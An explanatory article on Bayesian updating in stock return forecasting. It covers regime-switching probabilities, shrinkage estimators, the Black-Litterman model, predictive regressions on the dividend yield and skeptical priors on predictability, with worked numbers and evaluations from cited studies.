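# Bayesian updating in stock prediction: how new prices are combined with prior knowledge, and where the method fails

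## How a stock forecast is updated when new prices arrive

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs, expressed as probabilities, when new evidence arrives. In stock prediction, the evidence is usually a series of prices. The beliefs are about things that can only be inferred from prices, such as a stock's average return, how much its returns vary, or whether the market has entered a dangerous period.

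Most forecasters first convert prices into returns. The excess return is the return on a stock or index minus the return on a safe asset, such as a Treasury bill, over the same period. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually per year. Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, put the volatility of daily excess returns on the S&P 500 at 17.2% a year for 1970 to 2023, or about 1.1% a day. Volatility varies widely over time, and Pastor and Veronesi (2009), in *Learning in Financial Markets*, give a range from 10% a year in the mid-1990s to 70% in October 2008. An index that beats the safe asset by 6% a year beats it by only about 0.024% on an average day, so daily volatility is about 45 times as large as the average excess return the forecaster is trying to estimate.

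### Bayes' rule and one bad day

The rule needs two ingredients. The prior is the probability distribution that states what the forecaster believes about an unknown quantity before the new data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are for each possible value of that quantity. Multiply the two, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the posterior, the revised belief. In symbols, with θ for the unknown quantity, r for the new return and a vertical bar for "given":

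P(θ | r) = P(r | θ) × P(θ) / P(r)

The term P(r) does the rescaling. It is the sum of likelihood times prior over every possible θ.

Suppose the market is either calm, with a daily volatility of 1%, or turbulent, with a daily volatility of 2.5%. In both cases, returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. The forecaster assigns a 5% probability to turbulence at the start of the day, and the index then falls 3%. That is a move of three standard deviations in a calm market but only 1.2 in a turbulent one. The likelihood of the fall in each case is the height of the corresponding bell curve at −3%.

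| State | Prior | Likelihood of a 3% fall | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 52% |
| Turbulent | 5% | 0.0777 | 0.0039 | 48% |

One day's return has raised the probability of turbulence from 5% to about 48%. The forecaster ultimately needs the predictive distribution, which is the forecast distribution of the next return, averaged over everything still uncertain in the model. Here that means weighting the two bell curves by 52% and 48%. If the state stays the same overnight, the standard deviation of the next day's return rises from 1.1% to 1.9%, and the chance of another fall of more than 3% rises from 0.7% to 5.6%. The update changes the forecast of risk but not of direction. The average forecast is still zero, and a rise of 3% would have had exactly the same effect.

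The 2.5% is a reasonable choice. *libhmm* (2026) describes a software library for models of this kind and includes a three-state fit to 5,786 daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2022. In the most turbulent state, the scale of returns is 2.3% a day, and fat tails raise the standard deviation to roughly 2.8%. The mean return in that state is about −0.19% a day, which is small next to the volatility.

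### Yesterday's posterior, today's prior

On the next morning the forecaster does not go back to 5%. The 48% is now the prior. If the index rises 1%, the same arithmetic brings the probability of turbulence down to 36%; if it falls another 3%, the probability jumps to 94%. (The dividing line is a move of about 1.5% in either direction. Anything smaller counts as evidence of calm.) Written for any day t:

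P(θ | r₁, …, rₜ) ∝ P(rₜ | θ) × P(θ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior holds everything the model can use from the old prices, so the forecaster need not keep them.

For an unknown average return the recursion has an especially simple form, which Pastor and Veronesi set out. With a normal prior and known volatility, the new estimate equals the old one plus a fraction m of the forecast error:

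new estimate = old estimate + m × (observed return − old estimate), with m = 1 / (1 + σ²/s²)

Here σ is the volatility of returns and s is the standard deviation of the forecaster's belief about the average return. If σ is 1% a day and s is 5 percentage points a year, m is about 0.0004. The 3% fall that greatly changed the belief about turbulence then lowers the estimated average by only 0.3 percentage points a year, so the forecaster learns about average returns slowly.

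These updates need a likelihood that still describes the market. The 48% depends heavily on the normal curve, under which a calm market almost never falls 3%. Student-t distributions with five degrees of freedom look similar in the middle but have fatter tails, and with the same prior, volatilities and fall, they give a 29% probability of turbulence. The rule also can't show that both descriptions of the market are wrong. If volatility settled at 2%, the posterior probability of the 2.5% description would eventually approach certainty, because 1% fits even worse.

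The recursion also assumes that θ never changes, so the order of the returns makes no difference, and a return from ten years ago counts as much as yesterday's. In the example, after 250 ordinary calm days the probability of turbulence would be so close to zero that it would take about 74 ordinary turbulent days to bring it back to 50%. That is more than three months, which is too long for a trader to wait before recognizing that the market has changed.

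### When the market itself changes

Stationarity means that the statistical behaviour of returns does not change over time. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024) point out in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* that many forecasting methods assume stationarity, although real data can shift gradually or abruptly. They cite price shocks after major news as an example of an abrupt shift. A regime is a period in which the parameters that generate returns stay the same. A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in those parameters.

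A market with distinct regimes can still be stationary over the long run if it alternates between the same calm and turbulent states with constant chances of switching, even though no single month looks like the average. Old data remain useful in such a market because the old states return, but that reason doesn't apply after a break to conditions without precedent. Duran-Martin and colleagues separate methods for data whose segments repeat from methods for data whose segments do not, and Pastor and Veronesi note that past data become less useful for forecasting after a shift in regime.

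When regimes recur, a small extra step between the posterior and the next prior accounts for the chance that the market changes regime overnight. If a turbulent market has a 95% chance of staying turbulent and a calm one has a 2% chance of turning turbulent, the 48% posterior probability of turbulence becomes a prior of 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.02, or about 47%. This step makes little difference after one day but a large one after a year of calm, because it keeps the prior for turbulence from dropping below 2%. From that level, a single 3% fall in the price raises the probability of turbulence to 26%.

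*Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) gives this two-step formula and warns about how researchers use it. A *filtered* probability uses only returns up to a given day, while a *smoothed* probability also uses later ones and so dates the start of a crisis far better than anyone could have at the time. Even a filtered probability depends on later data if the researcher estimated the volatilities and switching probabilities on the whole sample. The *libhmm* estimates above come from such a full-sample fit, so they are fine as a description of 2000 to 2022 but are not evidence that an investor could have forecast anything in 2008.

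### How researchers judge a forecast

For that reason the usual tests rely on data that played no part in fitting the model. The commonest measure is out-of-sample R², the share by which a forecast cuts squared error against a simple benchmark:

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − forecastₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − benchmarkₜ)²

*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) uses monthly data to forecast S&P 500 returns and compares each forecast with the average of all returns up to the month before. A negative out-of-sample R² means that the average predicted returns better than the forecasts did.

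The choice of benchmark can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 individual stocks and compared the errors with those of a constant forecast of zero. Against that benchmark, a simple regression on three characteristics of each stock scored 0.16%, and the best neural network scored 0.40%. Against historical averages, the same regression scored 3.74%, because a stock's historical average predicts its returns much worse than a forecast of zero does.

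Campbell and Thompson show that a forecast with a monthly out-of-sample R² below 1% can still be useful to an investor. The right comparison is with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its volatility. For US stocks since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, which gives a square of 1.2%. An investor who holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low raises the portfolio's average excess return by a proportion of roughly R² divided by that square. One of their predictors, a smoothed ratio of earnings to price, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. That gives a gain of 36%, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for a moderately risk-averse investor. The average excess return on stocks is small relative to their monthly volatility, so a forecast that explains little of the monthly variation can still raise an investor's return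 considerably.

Over shorter horizons, a forecast can be useful with a smaller R². Scaled to a single day, the squared Sharpe ratio is about 0.06%, so a daily R² of 0.05% would nearly double the average excess return before trading costs, which reduce returns far more for someone who trades every day. Campbell and Thompson also argue that investors should suspect a forecast with a large R² is spurious, because it would be too profitable to believe.

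Part of the 36% is payment for taking more risk. The certainty equivalent return corrects for this by giving the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky strategy. It is commonly calculated as the average return minus half the investor's risk aversion times the variance. With a risk aversion of three, an index that earns 6% a year above the safe asset at 17.2% volatility is worth about 1.6% a year above it. The difference in certainty equivalent between two strategies is the yearly fee an investor would pay to switch. Campbell and Thompson allowed the share in stocks to range from zero to 150% and commonly found gains of half a percentage point a year over forecasting with the historical average, again before costs.

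The measures can disagree. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* describes cases in which returns are predictable and a portfolio earns a positive average return beyond what its market risk explains, even though out-of-sample R² is negative. Sharpe ratios can instead overstate a forecast's value, since a high one may be luck. Gu and colleagues, testing on 1987 to 2016, reported a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.77 for an investor who moved in and out of the S&P 500 on neural-network forecasts, against 0.51 for one who held the index. With thirty years of data, however, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is nearly 0.2. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) revisited the same setting with tests that allow for error in the forecasts themselves, and found that no market-timing strategy significantly beat any benchmark. The strongest results for long-short portfolios,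 which buy the stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest, held up under these tests.

### Updating and refitting

Woitschig and West (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting*, ran the daily recursion on the S&P index and nine sector funds over 6,538 trading days, from January 2000 to the end of 2025. Each day's posterior becomes the next day's prior after a discount factor, 0.925 in their basic version, reduces the weight of the accumulated evidence about volatility. Older returns therefore count for less, and the evidence never amounts to more than about 13 days' worth of returns. The predictive distribution is a Student-t, which has fat tails because the volatility is itself uncertain.

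They then added a second daily measurement, an estimate of variance from the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, and gave it 2.75 times the weight of a single closing price in estimating volatility. With every setting fixed in advance, the expanded model assigned higher probability to the prices that followed than a simpler model from the same family did, for all ten series from 2010 to 2025. In several funds, the advantage rose sharply in the first weeks of 2020, as the pandemic reached the markets. Because the two models belong to the same family, the result is stronger evidence that the extra data helps than that Bayesian methods outperform their rivals.

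Most machine-learning systems instead keep their parameters fixed between periodic refits. Gu and colleagues refitted their models once a year, on a training sample that grew by a year each time, because monthly refitting would have taken too much computing. Between refits, a new price changes the forecast only as an input, such as last month's return, to a formula with fixed parameters. The penalties that restrain those parameters can resemble a prior, but the model carries no posterior from one month to the next. A 3% fall would change the volatility estimate in Woitschig and West's model that same evening, but it might not affect a yearly model's parameters until the following year. The claim that Bayes' rule is the core of machine-learning stock prediction therefore needs to be checked against how each system learns.

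## Priors about average returns, 1965 to 1992

The average return is easy to define but very hard to estimate from prices. Much of the Bayesian work on investment from 1965 to 1992 was about what an investor should believe about average returns, and how far new prices should change that belief. The models in this work treat the true average as constant. Models in which it changes over time became common later.

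### What a year of returns is worth

Suppose a forecaster believes that a stock index earns an average excess return μ of about 5% a year. The prior is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ = 5% and standard deviation s = 2%, so the forecaster is about 95% sure that the true average lies between 1% and 9%. The index has a known volatility σ of 16% a year. Over T years, it earns an observed average of r̄. Leaving out constants, the two ingredients of Bayes' rule are:

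prior: exp[−(μ − μ₀)² / 2s²]

likelihood: exp[−T(r̄ − μ)² / 2σ²]

Multiplying them adds the exponents. The sum is still quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

posterior mean = (μ₀/s² + T r̄/σ²) / (1/s² + T/σ²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + T/σ²)

Statisticians call one over a variance the precision. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the observed mean, each weighted by its precision. The weight on the data simplifies to

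T / (T + σ²/s²)

With these numbers, σ²/s² is 256/4, or 64. A full year of returns gets a weight of 1/65, about 1.5%. If the index returns 20 percentage points less than the safe asset in that year, the forecast falls only from 5% to 4.6%. The prior and the data get equal weight after 64 years, so holding this prior is like having already seen 64 years of returns that averaged 5%.

The same formula works for a single day, with T = 1/252. A 3% fall in one day is an annual rate of −756%, but its weight is about 0.006%, so the forecast moves only from 5.00% to about 4.95%. Updating every evening for a year leads to the same belief as updating once at the end of the year.

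Pastor and Veronesi point out that the posterior variance depends on the number of observations but not on their values. After one year the standard deviation of the belief falls from 2.00% to 1.98%, whether the market has boomed or crashed. This is a weakness of the model, because even a return that the prior made very unlikely leaves the forecaster slightly more confident.

### Why daily prices do not help with the average

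*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) showed that 252 daily returns contain no more information about the average than one yearly return. Logarithmic returns add up to the logarithm of the last price minus the logarithm of the first, because every price in between cancels out. The estimated average therefore depends only on those two prices and the length of time between them.

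Volatility is different, because the size of each daily move is a separate piece of evidence about it. For a constant average and volatility, Merton's formulas give the average a standard error of σ/√T, where T is the number of years. The standard error of the volatility is roughly σ/√(2n), where n is the number of returns. One year of data on an index with 16% volatility gives:

| Returns used | Error in the average return | Error in the volatility |
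|---|---|---|
| 12 monthly | 16 points | 3.3 points |
| 52 weekly | 16 points | 1.6 points |
| 252 daily | 16 points | 0.7 points |

The middle column improves only with a longer history, and the improvement is slow. An investor would need 256 years of data to reduce the error in the average to one percentage point, and few people would believe that the true average had stayed constant for that long.

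Merton also found a limit to how much daily data improve estimates of volatility. Many stocks in an index last trade some time before the close, so part of today's news appears in tomorrow's index return. Adding up squared daily returns therefore understates the variance. In his daily data from July 1962 to June 1978, the raw sum captured only about 59% of the corrected variance.

His method for estimating the average was partly Bayesian. Risk-averse investors would not hold the whole stock market unless they expected it to earn more than the safe asset, so he ruled out negative values and used a uniform prior between zero and an upper limit. Suppose 16 years of returns give an average excess return of −2% with a standard error of 4 points. If the upper limit is high enough not to matter, the posterior mean is about +2.6%. Most of the difference between −2% and +2.6% comes from the economic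 argument, and investors who doubt that argument have no reason to accept the forecast.

### From an average to a forecast distribution

An investor needs more than an estimate of the average return. Arnold Zellner and V. K. Chetty addressed this problem in *Prediction and Decision Problems in Regression Models from the Bayesian Point of View* (1965). According to Avramov and Zhou's *Bayesian Portfolio Analysis* (2009), Zellner and Chetty pioneered the use of the predictive distribution for decisions in general, and the first applications in finance followed in the 1970s.

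The ordinary method was to estimate the average and the volatility, and then choose a portfolio as if both estimates were exact. The Bayesian method uses the predictive distribution instead:

P(next return | data) = ∫ P(next return | θ) × P(θ | data) dθ

The investor then chooses the portfolio with the highest expected utility under that distribution. In the index example, after one year of data, the predictive variance is σ² plus the remaining variance of the belief about μ, or 256 + 3.9. Uncertainty about μ therefore raises the standard deviation of next year's return only from 16.0% to 16.1%.

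The extra uncertainty matters much more over a longer horizon, because a mistake about the average repeats every year, while good and bad years partly offset each other. It raises the standard deviation of the sum of the next 30 yearly returns from 88 to 106 percentage points. Avramov and Zhou cite Barberis (2000), in which, if returns are unpredictable, investors who allow for this uncertainty put less into stocks the longer their horizon.

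Avramov and Zhou show that a Bayesian investor with many assets and a diffuse prior, meaning one spread so widely that it favours no particular values, holds the same mix of risky assets as an investor who trusts the estimates completely. The Bayesian investor only scales every position by (T − N − 2)/(T + 1), where T is the number of observations and N the number of assets. For 50 stocks and ten years of monthly returns, this factor is 56%. An ordinary correction for statistical bias gives 57%. Avramov and Zhou also cite a non-Bayesian rule that does better than the Bayesian one whatever the true averages are, and its factor in this case would be 32%. None of these corrections changes the mix, which still favours whichever stocks happened to do well. To change the mix, the investor needs a prior that favours some values over others.

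### Shrinking the averages of many assets

*Bayes-Stein Estimation for Portfolio Analysis* (Jorion, 1986) used a result by Charles Stein about estimating three or more averages together. Shrinking the separate sample averages towards a common value can reduce the total expected squared error, whatever the true averages are, although the estimate for a particular asset may get worse. The common value need not be right, provided that the amount of shrinkage is properly chosen, as the textbook section *Prior information* notes.

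Jorion's target was the estimated average return of the portfolio with the lowest possible variance, μ_g. Each asset's new estimate is

(1 − v) × its own sample average + v × μ_g

with v = (N + 2) / [(N + 2) + T × d²]

The term d² measures how far the sample averages are from the target, after adjusting for the assets' volatilities and correlations. In matrix form it is (μ̂ − μ_g1)′Σ⁻¹(μ̂ − μ_g1), where μ̂ lists the sample averages, 1 is a column of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix.

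For example, suppose ten uncorrelated assets each have a volatility of 20% and 30 years of data, and their sample averages have a standard deviation of 4 points around a common 6% a year. Then d² is 0.4, T × d² is 12, and v is 12/24, or one half. The forecast for an asset that averaged 12% is therefore 9%, halfway between 6% and 12%. Heavy shrinkage makes sense because chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 3.5 points even if all ten assets had the same true average. If the standard deviation were 8 points, v would fall to 20%.

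The same returns thus determine both the sample averages and how much weight to give them. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and it departs from the strict definition of a prior as a belief held before seeing the data. Jorion tested shrinkage in a simulation and found significant gains in portfolio selection. Avramov and Zhou report that later studies also found a substantial improvement over using the sample averages alone.

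### The market portfolio as a prior

Using the same target for every asset's average return ignores the fact that investors usually want a higher return for holding a riskier asset. In *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies* (1991), Fischer Black and Robert Litterman of Goldman Sachs made this objection to using equal average returns as a neutral starting point. Goldman Sachs had introduced their model for bonds and currencies in 1990. They added equities in 1991 and reached a wider professional readership with *Global Portfolio Optimization* (1992).

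They were trying to fix the absurd recommendations that portfolio software produced. Using monthly data for seven countries from January 1975 to August 1991, they fed past average returns into a standard optimizer and prohibited short positions, which are bets that an asset will do badly. The optimizer put money into only two of the 14 bond and equity markets. Small changes in the forecasts also had large effects. Starting from a sensible portfolio, they raised the expected annual return on US bonds by 0.8 percentage points and lowered that on US shares by 2.5 percentage points. With short positions allowed, the recommended holding of US bonds rose from 16% of the portfolio to 113%, and that of US shares fell from 30% to −31%.

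Black and Litterman took their prior from the holdings of all investors together. In the capital asset pricing model, a theory of how markets reward risk, the market as a whole is the best portfolio for an average investor. They therefore ran the optimizer backwards and asked what expected returns would make investors want to hold each asset in exactly the proportion that exists:

Π = δΣW

W lists each asset's share of total market value, Σ is the covariance matrix, δ measures risk aversion, and Π contains the implied excess returns. Black and Litterman assumed that expected returns can depart from this equilibrium but seldom move far from it, because the resulting imbalances push them back. The prior for the true expected returns is normal, with mean Π and covariance matrix τΣ, where τ is a small number.

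An investor's opinions, which the model calls views, enter as noisy observations of the expected returns:

P × E[R] = Q + ε, with ε normal, mean zero and covariance matrix Ω

Each row of P picks out the assets in one view, Q gives the size of each view, and Ω its uncertainty. Black and Litterman suggested thinking of a view as a sample of future returns in which the investor could see only, say, the difference between two assets. The posterior mean is the many-asset version of the precision-weighted average:

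E[R] = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + P′Ω⁻¹P]⁻¹ × [(τΣ)⁻¹Π + P′Ω⁻¹Q]

Florencio (2026), in *Grounding Investor Views*, writes the same result as the prior plus a correction:

E[R] = Π + τΣP′(PτΣP′ + Ω)⁻¹(Q − PΠ)

The last bracket is the gap between the investor's view and what the market already implies.

Consider a market with two stocks. A makes up 60% of it and has a volatility of 20%, while B makes up 40% and has a volatility of 15%. Their correlation is 0.5. With δ = 2.5, the implied excess returns are 7.5% for A and 4.5% for B, so the prior has A ahead by 3 points a year. An investor thinks that B will beat A by 1 point. If τ is 0.05, the prior standard deviation for the gap is about 4 points, and suppose that the investor is equally unsure of the view. The posterior then lies halfway between the two, with A ahead by 1 point:

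| | Market weight | Prior return | Posterior return | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 60% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 35% |
| Stock B | 40% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 65% |

The weights ignore the small extra risk from uncertainty about the averages. The forecast for A moves further than the forecast for B because A is more volatile, so its average return is more uncertain under the prior. With more assets, a view can also change forecasts for assets that the investor never mentioned. Black and Litterman tried a view that US shares would beat US bonds by only 2 percentage points a year, compared with 5.5 in equilibrium. The forecast for Canadian shares fell from 7.3% to 4.6% because they tend to move with US shares.

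Past returns now affect the forecast of average returns only through the covariances, while the latest prices affect it through the market weights. If A's price rises 20% and B's stays the same, A becomes 64% of the market and its implied return rises from 7.5% to about 7.8%, with δ and the covariances fixed. This may seem backwards to anyone who expects lower returns from an expensive stock, and forecasts based on dividend yields do fall when the price rises.

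Avramov and Zhou consider the Black-Litterman model not entirely Bayesian, because it does not specify the process that generates returns or use the predictive density. The early historical tests also provide little evidence about its updating. In monthly simulations from July 1981 to August 1991, Black and Litterman found that strategies based on high-yielding currencies and on high dividend yields relative to bond yields did remarkably well, while buying high-yielding bonds did not improve returns. But they gave every view 100% confidence, so they did not test how to weigh an uncertain view against the market. They also warned that any such simulation tests both the model and the strategy that produces the views.

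### How strong should the prior be?

Economics helps much more with setting the centre of this prior than with setting its width, which depends on τ. Black and Litterman argued that τ should be close to zero because an average return is much less uncertain than a single year's return, but they did not derive a specific value from this argument. Florencio reports that τ is usually set between 0.01 and 0.05 and calls it difficult to calibrate.

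In the normal-mean update, a prior with scale τ carries as much weight as 1/τ periods of data. With yearly returns, a τ of 0.05 is equivalent to 20 years of data, and 0.01 to 100 years. The earlier index prior, equivalent to 64 years, has a τ of about 0.016. If someone uses monthly covariances and monthly expected returns but leaves τ at 0.05, the prior is equivalent to only 20 months of data.

In the two-stock example, lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.01, both within the usual range, raises the share of the portfolio in A from 35% to 52% when the view and its uncertainty stay the same. The investor's confidence is no easier to set. An investor who states an uncertainty of even 4 points about the gap is claiming as much knowledge as 20 years of observed returns on the two stocks would provide.

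A common shortcut sets Ω equal to a constant times PτΣP′. Then τ cancels out of the posterior mean, and the constant alone determines how far the forecast moves. Florencio describes that constant as ad hoc. Black and Litterman's three-asset example shows how easily variances can be scaled inconsistently. The view is that the first asset will outperform the second by 2, with a variance of 1, and the published posterior gap is 1.6. That result requires either that τ is 1 or that the view's variance is also multiplied by τ. With a τ of 0.05 and the stated variance, the gap would be 0.35.

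### Taking the views from a language model

The Black-Litterman model needs views as input, and researchers have tried to obtain them from language models. In *Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models from 2024 the name, industry and past two weeks of daily returns of each of 50 large US companies. Each language model predicted the company's average daily return for the next two weeks. The researchers used the mean of ten answers as the view and their variance as its uncertainty, and set τ to 0.025. They rebalanced the portfolios every two weeks from June 2024 to February 2025.

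| Portfolio | Annualized growth | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Views from Llama 3.1 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Views from Qwen 2 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Views from GPT-4o mini | −13% | −0.51 |
| Views from Gemma | −26% | −1.48 |
| Equal amounts of all 50 stocks | 36% | 2.51 |
| S&P 500 | 12% | 0.72 |

These results do not establish that language models supply useful views. Two of the four portfolios lost money, and holding equal amounts of each stock gave the best Sharpe ratio. Lee and colleagues chose the 50 companies by market value on March 26, 2025, after the test had ended, which favoured stocks that had risen. That probably explains much of the gap between the equal-weighted portfolio and the S&P 500. With only eight months of returns, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.2, too large to tell the Llama portfolio from the index. In a revised version, *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman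 Portfolio Optimization* (2025), they report that portfolios based on the top-performing models significantly beat traditional ones, but an investor would have needed to know in advance which models would perform best.

The study measures a model's confidence by the variance of its repeated answers, which shows how consistent the model is, not how accurate. A model that gave the same wrong forecast ten times would have a variance of zero, and the formula would treat its view as certain. The diagonal Ω also treats the errors in the 50 views as independent, although a model that overestimates one technology company's return may well overestimate the others'. Because the views are daily returns, using daily covariances gives the market prior the weight of only 40 trading days of data, so the prior does little to correct a wrong view that has a low variance.

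More capable systems can still use the wrong prior. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in investment management, includes 40 Black–Litterman tasks. One common failure listed in its description is using the supplied expected returns as the prior instead of deriving them from market weights. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three ways of asking for stock recommendations and found recurring reasoning failures, including financial misconceptions. Florencio proposes deriving a view's uncertainty from the probabilities that a neural network assigns to "bullish", "neutral" and "bearish". The proposal is theoretical, and those probabilities would need checking against later returns before an investor could use them to measure confidence.

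## Forecasts from the dividend yield and their failure in the 1990s

If the true average return is constant, an investor should expect the same return from stocks whether they are cheap or expensive. By the 1980s many economists doubted that it was constant. Their favourite measure of cheapness was the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current price. When investors demand a higher return, they pay less for the same dividends, so the yield rises. High yields should therefore be followed by high returns.

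A predictive regression puts this idea into an equation:

rₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here xₜ is today's yield, rₜ₊₁ is the next period's excess return and uₜ₊₁ is the part of the return that nobody could foresee. The slope β gives the change in the forecast when the yield rises by one point. A second equation describes how the yield itself moves:

xₜ₊₁ = θ + ρxₜ + vₜ₊₁

If ρ is close to one, the yield is persistent and stays far from its average for a long time.

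Barberis, in *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable*, fitted both equations to monthly US data from June 1952 to December 1995. The slope was 0.51 and ρ was 0.977. At the average yield of 3.75%, the forecast excess return is about 0.5% a month. It rises to 0.9% when the yield is one standard deviation higher, at 4.59%, and falls below 0.1% when it is one standard deviation lower. Despite these big differences in the forecast, the yield explains only about 1% of the variance of monthly returns.

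### Why the slope is hard to estimate

With a ρ of 0.977, half of any gap between the yield and its average remains after two and a half years. The 43 years of data contain only about 17 such periods, so the 523 monthly observations provide much less evidence than 523 independent ones would. The estimated slope also depends on the sample period. Barberis reports 0.26 for 1927 to 1995, using returns adjusted for inflation, and 1.09 for 1986 to 1995, with a standard deviation of 0.83.

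Persistence also makes the ordinary least-squares estimate too high. Suppose the yield has no forecasting power. In any one sample it drifts up and down, and the sample average lies in the middle of the values it took. High yields therefore seem to fall back faster than they really do. The yield usually falls because the price has risen (the correlation between the two shocks, u and v, was −0.94 in these data), so high yields also seem to come before high returns.

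Robert Stambaugh analysed this error in *Predictive Regressions* (1999). With T observations, the slope is too high by roughly

−(σᵤᵥ / σᵥ²) × (1 + 3ρ) / T

where σᵤᵥ is the covariance of the two shocks and σᵥ² is the variance of the shock to the yield. Barberis's estimates give an error of about 0.17, a third of the slope. A prior that treats every slope as equally likely, as his does, leaves this error in place.

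### Investing on a weak regression

Kandel and Stambaugh (1996), in *On the Predictability of Stock Returns*, asked how a risk-averse Bayesian investor should use the dividend yield. They found that in monthly data the current yield can strongly affect the investor's split between stocks and cash, even when a standard test would not reject the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable.

A common rule sets the share in stocks equal to the forecast excess return divided by the product of risk aversion and variance. With Barberis's estimates, converted from logarithmic to ordinary returns, and a risk aversion of five, the share is about 68% when the yield is average, 118% when it is one standard deviation above average, and 17% when it is one below. Uncertainty about the slope hardly changes these shares, because it adds less than 1% to the variance of the next month's return. The investor in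 Kandel and Stambaugh starts with vague beliefs, so the prior does not restrain the response to the yield either.

Over ten years, uncertainty about the slope matters much more. Barberis studied an investor who chooses a portfolio once and then leaves it alone. The standard deviation of the ten-year cumulative excess return is 45% if returns are unpredictable, but 24% if the regression's estimates are taken as exact. The second figure is lower because a surprise rise in prices lowers the yield, which lowers the forecasts for later years, so good and bad returns partly cancel out. Stocks then look much safer to a long-term investor than to a short-term one.

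This cancelling depends on a slope that the investor doesn't know. When Barberis averaged over the posterior, long-term investors still held more stocks than short-term ones, but the difference was much smaller. With a risk aversion of ten, an investor who ignored the uncertainty would put over 30 percentage points too much into stocks at a ten-year horizon. The uncertainty also makes a long-term investor respond less to today's yield. With data from only 1986 to 1995, the ten-year allocation barely depends on the yield.

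### A prior on how predictable returns can be

An investor may have good reasons to doubt that returns are very predictable. In many economic models with rational investors and constant risk aversion, returns are not predictable at all. But it is hard to express this doubt as a prior on the slope β, because a slope of 0.5 implies more predictability if the predictor moves a lot than if it hardly moves.

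Wachter and Warusawitharana (2009), in *Predictable returns and asset allocation*, solved this by rescaling the slope:

η = βσₓ / σᵤ

where σₓ is the standard deviation of the predictor and σᵤ that of the unpredictable part of returns. The true R² of the regression then depends on η alone:

R² = η² / (1 + η²)

The prior for η is normal with a mean of zero. If its standard deviation is 0.04, the R² for quarterly returns exceeds 0.5% only when η is more than 0.071, or 1.77 standard deviations, from zero. The chance of that is about 7.6%. Wachter and Warusawitharana put the chance of this R² exceeding 2% at 0.05% under the same prior, and at 7.5% under a looser one with a standard deviation of 0.08.

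A prior standard deviation of 0.04 is again equivalent to a quantity of past data, in this case 1/0.04², or 625, quarters in which returns were unpredictable. The 211 quarters of actual data from 1952 to 2004 therefore get a weight of 211/836, about 25%. The looser prior is equivalent to 156 quarters, so the data get a weight of 57%. One of the study's predictors, the gap between five-year and three-month Treasury yields, had a least-squares slope of 0.89 for stocks. The posterior slopes were 0.22 and 0.51, almost exactly 25% and 57% of that.

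For the dividend yield, by contrast, the least-squares slope was 2.72, and even the diffuse prior reduced it to 1.46. (The study uses the logarithm of the yield, so its slopes are not comparable with Barberis's.) The looser sceptical prior reduced the slope only slightly further, to 1.41, and the tight one reduced it to 0.69. Much of the correction therefore came from modelling how the yield moves, which deals with the error that Stambaugh described.

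Wachter and Warusawitharana tested the priors on later returns by re-estimating the model every year from 1972 and choosing a new mix of stocks, ten-year Treasury bonds and Treasury bills each quarter. The table gives yearly certainty equivalent returns for an investor with a risk aversion of two who used the dividend yield. These returns include the return on the safe asset but not trading costs.

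| Belief about predictability | Test ending 1994 | Test ending 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None, whatever the data | 6.35% | 6.98% |
| Prior standard deviation 0.04 | 7.27% | 7.66% |
| Prior standard deviation 0.08 | 9.34% | 6.76% |
| Diffuse prior | 9.03% | 5.25% |
| Least squares, taken as exact | 2.60% | −2.63% |

The tight prior beat the constant forecast over both periods. To test whether luck could explain its gain of 0.7 points over the period ending in 2004, Wachter and Warusawitharana ran the same strategy on 300 simulated histories with unpredictable returns. The gain exceeded 0.6 points in only 5% of them. But they did not correct for having tried two sceptical priors, and the best prior changed with the end date. In 1994 an investor looking at past performance would have chosen the looser prior, which then did worse than ignoring the yield.

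### Averaging over many regressions

The sceptical prior still assumes some predictability, because it gives zero probability to a slope of exactly zero. *What is the chance that the equity premium varies over time?* (Wachter and Warusawitharana, 2015) therefore compares two models, one in which the average return varies with the dividend yield and one in which it is constant. The comparison depends on the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second. Each probability is an average over the prior for that model's parameters.

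With quarterly data from 1952 to 2009, the Bayes factor in favor of predictability was 6.13. An investor who initially gave predictability a 50% chance would raise it to 6.13/7.13, or 86%, and one who started at 20% would raise it to 61%. These figures assume an even chance that the R² exceeds 1% if returns are predictable.

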